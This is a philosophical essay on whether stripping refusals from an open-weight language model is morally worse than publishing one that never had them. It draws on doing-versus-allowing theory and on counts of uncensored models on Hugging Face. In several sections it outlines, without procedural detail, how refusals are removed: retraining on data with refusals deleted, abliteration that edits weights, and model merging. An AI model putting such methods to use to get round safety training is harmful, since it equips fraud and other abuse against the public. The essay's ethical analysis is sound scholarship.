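# Whether removing a model's refusals is morally worse than releasing a model that never had them

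## Models without refusals and the question being asked

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. The companies behind the best-known models train them to refuse some requests, such as a request for help building a bomb. Some published models don't refuse, either because the developer never trained them to or because someone removed the refusals from a model that had them and put the result online. Either way, the public gets a program that will help with nearly anything it can. Whether it is morally worse to publish a model with its refusals removed than one that never had them is less obvious than it looks, and people who agree that both models are dangerous, or that neither is, can still disagree about it.

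The question arises for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone with the hardware can download the model, run it, change it and share it. A company that keeps the weights on its own machines can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off users. Developers can't do this when someone runs a downloaded copy at home, so the most important safeguard is the tendency to refuse that was trained into the weights.

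### How a model comes to refuse

A developer first trains a model on a very large quantity of text, repeatedly adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The result is a base model, which can continue a recipe, a legal contract or a computer program. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because lists of questions are also common in text. Nothing in this stage teaches it to decline a request.

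A second stage of training teaches the base model to answer people. Eric Hartford, who develops models without refusals, described how this worked for open models at the time in his 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models*. The developer trains the base model further on instructions paired with good answers, and the model learns to answer. If some of those answers are refusals, the model also learns to refuse, including which requests to refuse and what wording to use. Developers of open models mostly got their answers by putting the questions to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to refuse. The open models therefore learned to refuse as well, sometimes without their developers having decided that they should.

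Larger developers deliberately train their models to refuse, using more elaborate methods. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, described the two usual ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict those judgements, then uses the predictions to train the first model further. Direct preference optimization skips the second model and adjusts the weights directly from the record of which answers people preferred. If people consistently prefer a refusal to a set of bomb-making instructions, the model becomes more likely to refuse. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, noted that some harmful requests still get through and that users complain of refusals to innocent ones.

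Developers train a model to refuse after it has acquired most of its abilities, and this training changes the same weights that hold those abilities. This is roughly why a model can lose its refusals and stay useful. Sokhansanj, summarizing earlier experiments, reported that removing refusals did not substantially reduce performance on general tasks.

### Four routes to a model that does not refuse

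The simplest way to release a model without refusals is to publish a base model as it is. Mistral AI, a French company, did this in September 2023 with a model of seven billion parameters. *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* states that the model is "a pretrained base model and therefore does not have any moderation mechanisms". The "therefore" is reasonable, because a base model is what exists before anyone adds refusals.

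Mistral also published a version that it had trained to follow instructions, again without safeguards. The lack of refusals could not be explained this time by the absence of a second stage of training, because Mistral had carried out that stage and could have put refusals into the model. Mistral AI's *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1* card presented the model as a quick demonstration that the base model was easy to adapt. It stated that the model had no moderation mechanisms and that Mistral looked forward to working with the community on guardrails. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, Mistral added the statement about moderation only after the safety researcher Paul Röttger had posted examples of what the model would produce. Röttger objected mainly to Mistral's initial silence, telling the outlet that if the company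 meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have been explicit about that from the start.

The same article shows that a model released without added safeguards may still refuse some requests. Mistral's model gave instructions for some kinds of violence but refused to for others, in one case telling the user to see a therapist. A likely explanation is that it learned to refuse from its training data, as Hartford said other open models had. According to the model card, Mistral trained the instruct version on publicly available conversation datasets, and conversations in datasets from that period often included ChatGPT's refusals.

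Hartford instead changed the training data. WizardLM was an open model whose developers had trained it on instructions and answers as described above, refusals included. He quotes one case in which a word puzzle about a spy hiding a short message in a list of quotations was refused as a request for help with espionage. Hartford deleted as many of the refusals as he could find, along with answers he considered biased, and trained a base model on the rest, following the original developers' method as closely as he could. He published the result in 2023 as WizardLM-Uncensored, and his post defends such models on four grounds, including users' control over their own machines.

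In the last route, a third party takes a finished model that does refuse, alters its weights until it mostly stops refusing, and publishes the altered copy. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of who makes and copies these models, lists several families of methods. Some people train the model further so that it complies instead of refusing. Some edit the weights directly to suppress the internal pattern that refusal depends on, a method commonly called abliteration. Others blend an already altered model with a stronger one. The direct edits grew out of a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused, as Stokel-Walker (2026) summarised it in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

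Refusal removal in this sense permanently changes a model's weights, and everyone who downloads the altered copy gets the change. It differs from a jailbreak, where a user finds a wording that gets a refusing model to comply but the model still refuses the next user as before. Sokhansanj inferred from account names that individuals and small teams published most of the altered models. Businesses have since begun offering them too. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, one company was selling access to other developers' models with the guardrails removed by September 2026.

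### The case that does not sort

Mistral never added refusals to its model, while abliterating someone else's model removes them. Hartford's model doesn't fit neatly into either case. Nobody had trained his weights to refuse, so on a strict reading he removed nothing from them. But the recipe he followed included refusals, and he deleted them so that the finished model would comply.

A second developer who has never seen the WizardLM data could happen to write exactly the examples that Hartford kept. If she trained the same base model on them under identical conditions, she would get the same weights. Hartford deliberately left out a protection that the second developer never had. Because the weights are identical, any moral difference between the two developers has to lie in what they did and knew.

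It is also unclear whose decision Hartford was overriding. He says the refusals in such datasets came from ChatGPT. The developers of WizardLM may have wanted them, or may just have failed to remove them.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of the use of such models in cybercrime, explains training on refusal-filtered data separately from abliteration and illustrates the first with one of Hartford's WizardLM models. 10a Labs calls both "uncensoring". Neither classification settles the moral question, but Hartford's case can test any argument that removal is worse. An objection to damaging a working safeguard would not apply to him, but an objection to knowingly getting rid of a protection would.

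### How many there are

Five counts from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of scale. All of them concern Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models.

| Source | Period or date | What it covers, and the method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models whose recorded ancestry or training data suggests that they lack safeguards, traced outwards from a labelled starting set | 11,598 models |
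| Sokhansanj | To 9 September 2025 | Repositories with words such as "uncensored" in their names, tags or descriptions | 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Keyword searches plus the full output of known producers, sorted by an AI classifier | 12,360 repositories, 3,471 of them original models |
| Michigan Public (NPR) | May 2026 | Models that Hugging Face lists as abliterated | Over 6,000, against about 600 in 2024 |
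| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated or uncensored, or with the name of a removal tool | More than 6,500 |

The totals differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. A repository is a folder on the site, and many repositories hold the same model in another format. About two thirds of the 10a Labs total are copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. The 3,471 originals come closest to a count of separate acts by separate people, but that figure includes retraining on filtered data as well as altering finished models. It also relies on a single pass by GPT-5 that no human checked. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", and he kept doubtful cases, so some of his 8,608 may never have lost a safeguard. He also warned that a model in his set may still refuse some prompts.

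The Lin figure of 11,598 has a different problem. It includes models that never had refusals as well as models whose refusals were removed, so it can't be used as a measure of refusal removal. The researchers define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, however it came to lack them. They found that all 84 models in a random sample were uncensored, which gives the count some support. But the model they single out for its reach, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral's plain base model, which had no refusals removed.

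Nobody seems to have separately counted models released without refusals. Keyword searches find models advertised as uncensored but miss base models with dry technical descriptions, which may comply just as readily. So there is decent evidence that removing refusals is common and growing, but very little on whether it is more common than releasing models that never had them.

10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before a largely automatic tool for removing refusals appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The numbers are still small as a share of everything on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj's 8,608 models made up less than half of one per cent of the more than two million on the site when he took his count. The downloads he could track for them totalled about 43 million, not far above the 38 million for a single popular model with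 its ordinary training intact.

### The matched pair

Actual models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the moral question. Mistral's 2023 model is much weaker than a good open-weight model of 2026. Someone who thinks removing the newer model's refusals is worse than releasing Mistral's model may be reacting only to what the newer model can do. The comparison needs two releases that differ only in how the model came to lack refusals.

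Suppose a company trains a model to follow instructions, adds no refusals and uploads the weights. This company is a base publisher, which here means anyone who releases a model to which nobody added refusals, whether or not it is strictly a base model. On the same day, a remover strips the refusals from another company's refusal-trained model and uploads the altered copy to the same site. Suppose also that the two models score the same on every test of ability, that each complies with, say, 97 of the same 100 harmful requests, and that they are equally easy to run on the same laptop. These two releases are the matched pair.

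The condition about fuss excludes raw base models, which are awkward to use because they continue text and may not do what the user wanted. Most models with their refusals removed answer like an ordinary chatbot, so a fair comparison for them is closer to Mistral's instruct model than to its base model.

The pair holds the models equal, but their releases can still differ greatly. Only the remover's model has an original that still refuses and a developer who wanted it to refuse. The base publisher usually built the model, and so introduced both its abilities and its compliance. The remover added only the compliance, since the abilities were already available to anyone who could get past the refusals. The comparison also doesn't specify what either publisher knew or hoped for, or how much harm follows, which depends on what people could already download on the day of the upload.

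Close matches are probably uncommon. Removal can leave some refusals behind, and Mistral's model had a few even though the company added no safeguards. This limits how far a verdict on the pair applies to real cases. Even if removing refusals is worse when everything else is equal, a company that publishes a very capable model without them could be doing something much worse than a hobbyist who strips them from a weak one, because of what the capable model can do. The comparison can still show whether removal matters morally in itself, and perhaps how much.

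### What "worse" can mean

One act can be morally worse than the other without either being wrong. Someone who agrees with Hartford that models without refusals should exist can still ask which of the two publishers has more to answer for. "Has more to answer for" covers at least four different things.

One way removing refusals could be worse is that it may take a stronger reason to justify. Suppose security researchers need a model that will write attack code so that they can test their defences against it. That need might justify releasing a model that was never trained to refuse, but not quite justify stripping the refusals from a model that was. Removal could still be permissible given a strong enough reason, and needing a stronger reason implies nothing about the character of whoever does it.

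Blame depends on what a person knew, what they wanted and what they should have foreseen. 10a Labs found that 61 per cent of the producers in its survey had published exactly one uncensored model, and some of them were presumably trying out a tool to see what it did. A company is more blameworthy than a curious amateur who removes refusals if it releases a model without refusals after hearing that a fraud ring is waiting for it. One can hold this view and still think that removal is the harder kind of act to justify.

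The question can also mean which release does more harm, measured by how much worse off people are than they would have been without it. Someone who uploads the fortieth copy of a popular model with its refusals removed may change almost nothing. The first publisher of a capable model that never had refusals may change a lot, and so may the first person to remove refusals from a model that had no rival. On this reading, the answer depends mostly on timing and available substitutes, so either kind of release can be worse, depending on which two are compared.

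Lastly, one publisher may owe more than the other after someone uses its model to hurt people. It might have a duty to withdraw the model, warn others, help investigators or compensate the victims. Withdrawal is the least effective of these. By 10a Labs' count, other accounts repackage each original an average of 2.4 times, and the copies stay up when the first upload is taken down. Mistral released its 2023 model as a torrent, a form of file-sharing with no central copy to delete. A publisher with a duty to repair the harm will therefore have to do so mostly in other ways. It may have this duty even if it was not at fault, much as a careful driver who damages a fence has a reason to see it mended that a passer-by does not.

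Whether an act was justified, how much blame the person deserves, and whether the act made a difference are separate questions, and almost any combination of answers is possible. The traditional claim that doing harm is worse than allowing it is primarily about justification. Someone could accept that claim, agree that the remover does harm rather than allows it, and still think that the base model's publisher deserves more of the blame or that the remover's upload made no difference to anyone.

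## Doing harm, allowing harm and publishing a model

The most natural case against the remover is short:

1. The remover does something to a model by stripping out its refusals. The base publisher only fails to do something, because it never adds any.
2. So when people use the two models to hurt others, the remover has done harm and the base publisher has merely allowed it.
3. Doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm, other things being equal.
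4. So in a matched pair, removal is worse.

Most of the philosophical debate is about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, and there are good reasons to think it is. The argument has a problem at an earlier step, where it infers each publisher's connection to the person harmed from what that publisher did to a model. The base publisher also acted, by uploading the weights.

### Why doing harm might be worse

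The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is worse than allowing it, usually in the sense of being harder to justify. Philippa Foot defended it in *Killing and Letting Die* with two versions of a rescue. In both, some people are hurrying in a jeep to save five others from the tide. In the first, they hear of a sixth person who needs rescuing from something else, and they leave him to die because they have no time. In the second, the sixth person is stuck on a narrow road, in danger only from the jeep, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. One person dies and five live in both versions, yet most people agree with Foot that the rescuers may leave the man to die but may not run him over.

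Foot's explanation is that it matters how a person is related to the sequence of events that ends in a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the four relations she distinguished across several papers. A poisoner initiates a sequence by putting poison in a drink. Someone who pushes a boulder again as it is coming to rest sustains one. Enabling means removing a barrier that would have stopped the sequence, and forbearing to prevent means failing to step in. Foot counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and the other two as allowing it.

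She traced the moral difference to two kinds of rights. People have rights against interference, and they sometimes have rights to goods or services. Interfering with someone typically requires more justification than withholding help. Starting a fatal sequence interferes with the victim, whereas allowing one to continue normally only withholds help.

Foot did not think the difference between doing and allowing harm depended on whether someone moves or keeps still. She wrote that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, and doesn't merely allow it to be spoiled. She also thought that switching off a respirator would raise the same moral problems as failing to turn on one that had to be started every morning. So the distinction the simple argument begins with, between doing something and failing to do something, doesn't settle who did harm.

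Suppose a stranger downloads a model, has it write a convincing fraudulent email, and takes a pensioner's savings. Both publishers initiated the harmful sequence if it starts with the upload, and neither did if it starts when the stranger decides to commit fraud. Both supplied him with a tool, but supplying a tool is not one of the relations on Foot's list. The only relation that fits the remover and not the base publisher is enabling, which means removing a barrier, since a refusal is a kind of barrier. Foot classed enabling as a way of allowing harm, though other philosophers dispute this. On her account, the feature that sets the remover apart therefore counts towards allowing harm, whereas the simple argument requires it to count towards doing harm.

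### An omission inside an act

A factory sells a circular saw without a blade guard, and the buyer loses a finger. The factory failed to fit a guard, but it also sold the saw. A retired engineer next door could have made the buyer a guard and never offered, but he didn't supply the saw. The doctrine is lenient towards people who merely allow harm, and the engineer has a much better claim to that leniency than the factory does.

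The publisher of the base model is in the factory's position, because it left refusals out of the model and then published it. By contrast, a developer would merely allow harm if a thief copied its model and posted it online before the developer had added refusals. The developer might have been careless with security, but it would only have failed to prevent the resulting harm.

We can check this using Foot's two kinds of rights. The demand on the base publisher is only that it add refusals to its model or not publish it, and it can meet that demand by doing nothing. So if publishing the model wrongs the people it is later used against, it does so by interfering with them, not by withholding a service. The same is true of the remover, who could also have chosen not to publish.

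The two publishers do differ in what they did before uploading, since one removed refusals and the other omitted to add them, but neither step hurts anybody by itself. Scammers can't use an altered model to defraud pensioners if it never leaves the remover's computer, or a base model if its developer keeps it private. The earlier step affects the eventual victim only through the model that was published, and in a matched pair the two models are equivalent. The history could still matter if removing refusals wronged somebody else, such as the developer who put them in, but that would be a different complaint from the one in the simple argument.

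An omission can sometimes count as doing harm rather than allowing it. *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008) treats Foot's absent actor as someone who, by staying away, initiates a very short sequence that ends in a spoiled performance. Presumably this sounds right because the audience was entitled to a performance. If the public were also entitled to expect refusals from any chatbot a company publishes, leaving them out would look more like the actor's absence than the engineer's silence.

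### Quinn's and Bennett's tests

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, drew the line closer to where the simple argument draws it, between harmful action and harmful inaction. On his account, a person does harm if her most direct contribution to it is an action. One contribution is less direct than another if it helps to explain the harm only by explaining the other. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of these accounts, gives the example of a mountain rescuer who drives two injured men to hospital past a third man, who is in the path of a boulder. Driving is an action, but it explains the third man's death only by explaining why she didn't stop to help, so her most direct contribution is an inaction. If she had pushed the boulder towards him to clear the road, her most direct contribution would have been an action.

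The remover's edits to the weights and the base publisher's failure to train in refusals both explain the pensioner's loss only by explaining what kind of model went online. Each publisher's most direct contribution to the loss is the upload, which is an action. Quinn's account therefore treats the two publishers alike, even though it gives great weight to the difference between acting and not acting.

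According to the survey, Quinn never says what makes something an action. He gives no principled reason to count pushing a boulder as an action rather than a failure to leave it where it is. This is a serious gap in his theory, but it makes little difference here, since posting a file on the internet is an action on any ordinary understanding.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, described the contrast between doing and allowing harm as one between "because he did" and "because he didn't". To draw it without relying on the notion of an action, he considers all the ways a person could have moved at the time. If most of them would have avoided the harm, she is positively relevant to it, which roughly corresponds to doing. An example is someone who pours salt on a slug and kills it, since nearly anything else she could have done would have left it alive. If most of them would have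 led to the harm, she is negatively relevant, which roughly corresponds to allowing. An example is someone who fails to move a slug out of the path of a car, since nearly anything else she could have done would also have left it in the road.

Very few of the things the base publisher's staff could have done on release day would have put these weights online, and the same is true of the remover. So if the pensioner would have kept her savings without the release, whichever publisher made it is positively relevant to her loss.

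Bennett's test does separate the publishers if we apply it to a different result, the model's lack of refusals. A base model lacks refusals by default, and its developer could have added them only by doing one of a few specific things, so the developer is negatively relevant to their absence. The remover is positively relevant, because the downloaded model already had refusals and almost anything else the remover could have done would have left them in place. The simple argument is probably so appealing because it is right about the refusals. But the doctrine concerns harm, and the absence of a refusal doesn't itself harm anyone.

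There is also some reason to distrust the immediate impression that the remover does harm and the base publisher allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by Cushman and colleagues suggesting that people's moral judgement of an act affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing. Someone who already finds removal distasteful may be more inclined to call it doing harm because of that distaste, in which case the classification can't be used to support it.

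Bennett himself thought that the distinction made no moral difference. Sepielli's *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality* reconstructs his argument. When someone does harm, few of the ways she could have moved would have resulted in harm to the victim, whereas when someone allows harm, most of them would have. Other things being equal, this difference does not make doing harm worse than allowing it. Bennett thought doing harm seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid than allowing harm.

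A critic of removal can use that explanation. The remover can leave refusals in place with no effort, while a developer has to spend time and money to train them in. Each could also have avoided the harm by not publishing, but a company that abandons a release may give up much more than a hobbyist does. So the remover may have had an easier way to avoid the harm. This would count somewhat against removal, whether or not doing harm is worse than allowing it.

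The test has well-known counterexamples. In one, Henry keeps perfectly still, and dust settles on a tiny circuit and sets off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement by Henry would have prevented it. Under Bennett's test, Henry is positively relevant to the death, though most people would say he merely let Bill die. Bennett denied in *Positive and Negative Relevance* that this was a defect. Elsewhere he gave an example in which keeping still does seem to be doing harm: someone finds himself sitting on another person's chest and stays there until she suffocates.

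Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample is more directly relevant to publishing. An assassin named Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits to do it if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died anyway if Sassan had done most of the other things he could have done, so Bennett's test implies that Sassan merely allowed the death, when he plainly killed Victor. A publisher who said that forty similar models were already online would be making the same excuse. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* traces the mistake to the assumption that anyone who does or allows harm must have made the difference to whether it happened. The availability of similar models may well reduce how much harm a release adds, but the publisher is still releasing a model, not just failing to stop someone else from releasing one.

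### The user's decision

The stranger, rather than either publisher, defrauds the pensioner. He chose to download the model, decided what to ask it and sent the email. A traditional view in ethics and law is that someone who makes a free and informed choice of this kind is the one who does the harm, and that people who acted earlier at most gave him the opportunity. If this view holds without exception, the simple argument fails because neither publisher does harm.

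The view is hard to accept in its strongest form. Foot remarked that having someone killed isn't strictly killing him but "seems just the same morally speaking". Hiring an assassin is very different from publishing a model, though, because the client wants the death and asks for it, while a publisher may do neither.

The fact that a release only makes harm more likely doesn't show that the publisher merely allows it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a poisoner can kill even though there was a 20 per cent chance that the poison would fail. A fraudster who uses the model differs from the poison in that he could have decided not to go ahead.

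It may be better to ask about complicity, responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong. A person can be complicit in a fraud without defrauding anyone. How complicit she is plausibly depends on how much her contribution helped, what she knew and whether she shared the wrongdoer's aim. The two models in a matched pair help the fraudster equally. Their publishers' knowledge and aims may differ, but how a model came to lack refusals doesn't determine either.

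The appeal to later choices also has to be consistent. Someone who blames the remover may want to excuse the original developer, who published the abilities the fraudster eventually used, because somebody else chose to remove the refusals. But somebody else also chose to commit the fraud, and by the same reasoning this should reduce the remover's blame. One consistent position, which seems defensible, is that a later wrongdoer's choice excuses only those who took reasonable precautions against it. This would excuse the original developer, but not the remover or the base publisher.

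### Doing harm through a machine

The stranger in the example is also using a machine that composes its own output, and the cases about boulders and jeeps include no such machine. In *The New Trolley Problem*, a 2023 paper on driverless cars, Fiona Woollard argued that the distinction between doing and allowing may apply differently to the people who design, own and use them.

She starts from an account she developed earlier, on which someone does harm when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts leads from her behaviour to the harm. Substantial facts are roughly those that can form part of a sequence of events, as opposed to background conditions. If a man pushes a boulder and it rolls into someone and kills them, such a chain connects him with the death. If he merely fails to park his car in the path of a boulder that is already rolling, his only connection with the death is the absence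 of his car, which is a background condition. The distinction matters morally because of ownership. People's bodies and belongings are really theirs only if others may not intrude on them and their owners don't constantly have to put them at other people's service. Constraints against doing harm protect people from intrusion, and permissions to allow harm protect them from those constant demands.

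The first protection normally applies to what other people do. Lightning violates nobody's rights, and a driverless car is neither like lightning nor clearly an agent. But people can do harm through objects while doing nothing themselves. Quinn described a man on a train that is taking him to rescue five people. The man sees someone on the track and deliberately lets the train run on. Quinn thought that the man showed "a kind of complicity", because he controlled the train and intended it to continue, and that he does harm by not stopping it.

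Woollard accepts that people can do harm through objects but doubts that control and intention are the right conditions for it. Someone who could stop a log from rolling into his enemy, but happily lets it roll, has both control and intention yet seems only to allow the harm. A driver who is too frightened to swerve as his car skids into a pedestrian seems to do harm without intending it. She thinks this is because people identify a driver with his car and treat him as doing what it does. Nobody yet has quite that relation to a driverless car, and she thinks society may need conventions about who, if anyone, counts as having it. Some conventions would be unacceptable. A driverless car taking a patient to hospital must stop for a pedestrian trapped in the road ahead, even if the patient will die from the delay.

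The publisher of an open-weight model is further from the harm than a driver is, because it can't control the model or switch it off once people have copies. If anyone is like the driver, it is the user. This is true whether the publisher removed the model's refusals or released a model that never had them, so thinking of the model as an extension of someone's body gives no reason to treat the two publishers differently.

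Woollard's discussion of the second protection is more relevant to base publishers. She considers an empty driverless car that could save a crowd by accelerating into a skidding motorcyclist. Even if intervening were permissible, it might be too much to require of a human driver. Requiring it of an empty car doesn't put anyone's body at another person's service. Nor does it necessarily place a greater burden on the programmers, who already have to make the car respond somehow and could find either intervening or holding back technically harder to program.

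Mistral's instruct model fits this argument fairly well. The company had already taken on the task of training the model to respond to requests, so the objection that refusals would have been an additional service is weaker than it sounds. The argument fits a raw base model less well, because adding refusals would require a further stage of training the developer had not planned.

If the comparison between the publishers depends partly on conventions, it may not have a settled answer yet. A convention against publishing chatbots without refusals would count against the base publisher, while a convention of leaving existing safeguards alone would count against the remover. Röttger's complaint about Mistral relied on a more modest norm of disclosure, which either publisher could satisfy with a sentence on the download page.

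Judging a release by imagining a person in the model's place is also risky. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argued that it is sometimes permissible to programme a machine to do something that would be wrong for a human to do. If so, it might be wrong for a chemist to answer a question but permissible to publish a model that answers it. This would help defend a publisher who removed a model's refusals and one who released a model that never had them equally.

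### Rachels's bathtub

Even if the simple argument could be repaired, so that the remover did harm and the base publisher only allowed it, the difference might not matter. James Rachels argued in 1975 that it doesn't, using two cases. In the first, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. In the second, Jones sets out to drown his own young cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones behaves no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

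Like Rachels's pair, the matched pair varies one factor and holds everything else equal, so objections to his method apply to it too. Shelly Kagan objected that generalizing from one pair to all cases assumes that a factor contributes the same amount of badness wherever it appears, when factors might combine in some other way. One could describe another pair of cases in which killing looks far worse than letting die, and reach the opposite conclusion by the same method. So even if removing refusals made no moral difference in the matched pair, it could make one elsewhere, for instance where the remover had promised the developer not to alter the model.

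Quinn replied that the doctrine concerns how much justification an act needs, and doesn't imply that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die. In his example, the police need less justification than ordinary citizens to enter someone's house without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Removing a model's refusals could likewise need a stronger justification than releasing a model that never had them, even if doing either without justification would be equally bad. Smith and Jones both have no excuse, so on Quinn's view their cases are the wrong ones for testing the doctrine.

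Foot explained differently why the two are equally bad. On her view, Jones had a positive duty to save the child, from charity and from the special care that people owe to children, and breaking it was as bad as breaking the negative duty not to kill. In other circumstances the positive duty might give way when the negative one did not, as it does for the rescuers in the jeep. This difference would count against the remover only if some purpose, perhaps security research, excused the base publisher alone. But the researchers would get the same model from either publisher, with the same risk to everyone else, and if both publishers are breaking a negative duty, it is hard to see why the purpose should excuse only one.

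Other philosophers deny that the cousins are morally equal. Frances Kamm claimed that if bringing the child back required killing one of them, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. In a milder version of her test, the only way to repay the pensioner is to take the money from one of the publishers. It is not obvious that taking it from the remover would be fairer, although the doctrine clearly implies that it would be if the remover alone did the harm.

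Scott Hill pointed out that Jones could have killed the boy or let him die, whereas Smith could not have merely let him die. Hill added a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him anyway, and who seems worse than either Smith or Jones. A publisher who removes a model's refusals is a little like this third man, because they had a model that refused and chose to alter it. But the third man could have let the boy die by doing nothing, whereas neither publisher could have let the public get a model without refusals by doing nothing, unless somebody else was about to release one.

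### Whether the victim should care

Another objection is that the distinction doesn't seem to matter to the victim. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay from the blog Hands and Cities, imagines Maria driving to hospital, where she will die unless she arrives soon. In one case she passes Wilfred, who is injured and will die without her help. In the other he is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can get through only by running him over. According to the doctrine, she may save herself in the first case but must die in the second. Wilfred loses the same things either way, and the essay argues that he has no reason to prefer one death to the other. If he has no reason to care how he dies, it is strange that Maria must give up her life over the difference.

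The objection seems even stronger in the matched pair. The pensioner wants her savings back, and she might also reasonably care whether the fraudster singled her out or whether a publisher had been warned about him. But it is hard to think of a reason for her to care whether the model that wrote the email had once been able to refuse.

Liu's *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* offers a possible answer on behalf of victims in general. Killing someone and letting her die both take away her life and her authority over it, but killing also interferes unjustly with her control over herself, which Liu counts as a further evil. To show that interference is objectionable even when the victim loses nothing, Liu imagines a neuroscientist who tries to control someone's mind with a device that has no effect. The neuroscientist still wrongs that person.

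The essay anticipates part of this answer. It allows that Wilfred might care about being wronged, but holds that using this concern to explain why killing is the worse wrong would be circular. Liu's neuroscientist case is some evidence that interference matters on its own, so the circularity may be avoidable. Even so, Liu's answer doesn't support the simple argument, because the fraudster interferes with the pensioner in both of the matched cases. The remover's only additional interference was with a set of weights that never belonged to the pensioner.

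The essay argues against the idea that the distinction matters in itself, but it leaves room for practical reasons to observe it. People might be better off with a norm against removing safeguards, because it is easy to state and anyone can check a suspicious model against the original. A norm requiring every publisher to add refusals would need agreement on what to refuse and how reliably. That would be a reason to treat removal more severely, even if it wrongs the pensioner no more than the other release does. The strength of this reason depends on how much harm the norm would prevent, which may not be much if the fraudster can just as easily download a model that never had refusals.

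## Is removing a safeguard doing, allowing or enabling?

Removing a model's refusals takes away a barrier, unlike releasing a model that never had them. Foot counted taking away a barrier as a way of allowing harm. If she was right about every case, the only feature that distinguishes the remover counts in the remover's favour. Many philosophers think she was wrong about some cases, and their alternative accounts might rescue the simple argument by classifying the remover as doing harm.

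### Four test cases

Philosophers argue about this with a small stock of examples, four of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets side by side.

In the Burning Building case, a person trapped at the top of a burning building jumps. A firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath and runs off to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy pulls the net away, and the jumper hits the ground and dies.

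In Impoverished Village, you have given your accountant power of attorney. You learn that, because of a misunderstanding, he is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save the lives of people in a remote village. You phone and tell him not to.

In the Hospital case, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it. She unplugs the first patient to save the five.

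In Gallows, an innocent man is standing on a trapdoor with a noose round his neck. Someone pulls the lever.

Everyone in these cases acts by removing something that was keeping people alive or would soon have done so. Yet the enemy and the person at the lever seem to kill, while the donor and the doctor seem only to let people die. A theory of removal has to fit these judgments or explain why they are mistaken.

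An act that only removes something can still fully count as doing harm. Shooting someone is a clear case of doing harm, yet in many guns, as Jonathan Schaffer pointed out, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier.

### Four kinds of answer

On Quinn's and Bennett's accounts, every such removal is a doing, because the harm results from something the person did. This is the right result in the cases of the enemy and the lever. But it also implies that the donor who phones the accountant does harm to the villagers, which is hard to believe. Quinn thought his account might need "special amendments" for some withdrawals of aid, but *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* criticizes him for never explaining them.

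Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, argue similarly about life support. On their analysis, you let something happen only if it will happen unless things change, you know you could cause a change that prevents it, and you decide not to. Someone who switches off a life-support machine causes a change, so she causes the death, whoever owns the machine. Persson and Savulescu accept this conclusion because they don't think causing a death is in itself harder to justify than letting one occur.

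Samuel Rickless defends Foot's view that every removal is an allowing against the cases of the enemy and the gallows. He attributes the reaction to the enemy to malice, which needs a separate discussion. He argues that nothing was threatening the man on the gallows until someone pulled the lever, so pulling it starts a harmful sequence rather than merely letting one through.

This reply implies that some of the harm from removing refusals may count as harm done, even on the view most favourable to the remover. Suppose a fraudster already has a list of pensioners and asks a model to write the email, and the model refuses. The refusal is holding back a harm already on its way, much as the net would have stopped the fall. Now suppose a different man had never thought of fraud until he came across a model that would help him. Nobody was threatening his victim before, so her position is closer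 to that of the man on the trapdoor. A published model can reach both men. The same reasoning applies to harm that began when someone came across the base publisher's model.

Jeff McMahan thinks that removing a barrier sometimes counts as doing harm and sometimes as allowing it. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), he proposed distinguishing the cases by who provided the barrier and what state it was in. Woollard also divides the cases, mainly by who the barrier belongs to.

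Other philosophers treat removals as a separate category. Matthew Hanser calls this category "preventing people from being saved". He thinks it is morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victim needed didn't belong to the person who withheld them.

Timothy Hall writes about denying resources, and he argues that earlier accounts failed to show that this has anything significant in common with allowing harm by failing to act. He thinks the morality of denying someone a resource depends largely on who has a right to it, and that ordinary doing and allowing don't depend on this in the same way. He also argues that the rules about ordinary harm come from rights people have before any political arrangements exist, and that the rules about resources don't. So on Hall's view, whether someone may remove a model's refusals would depend heavily on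 a society's rules about who controls a published model.

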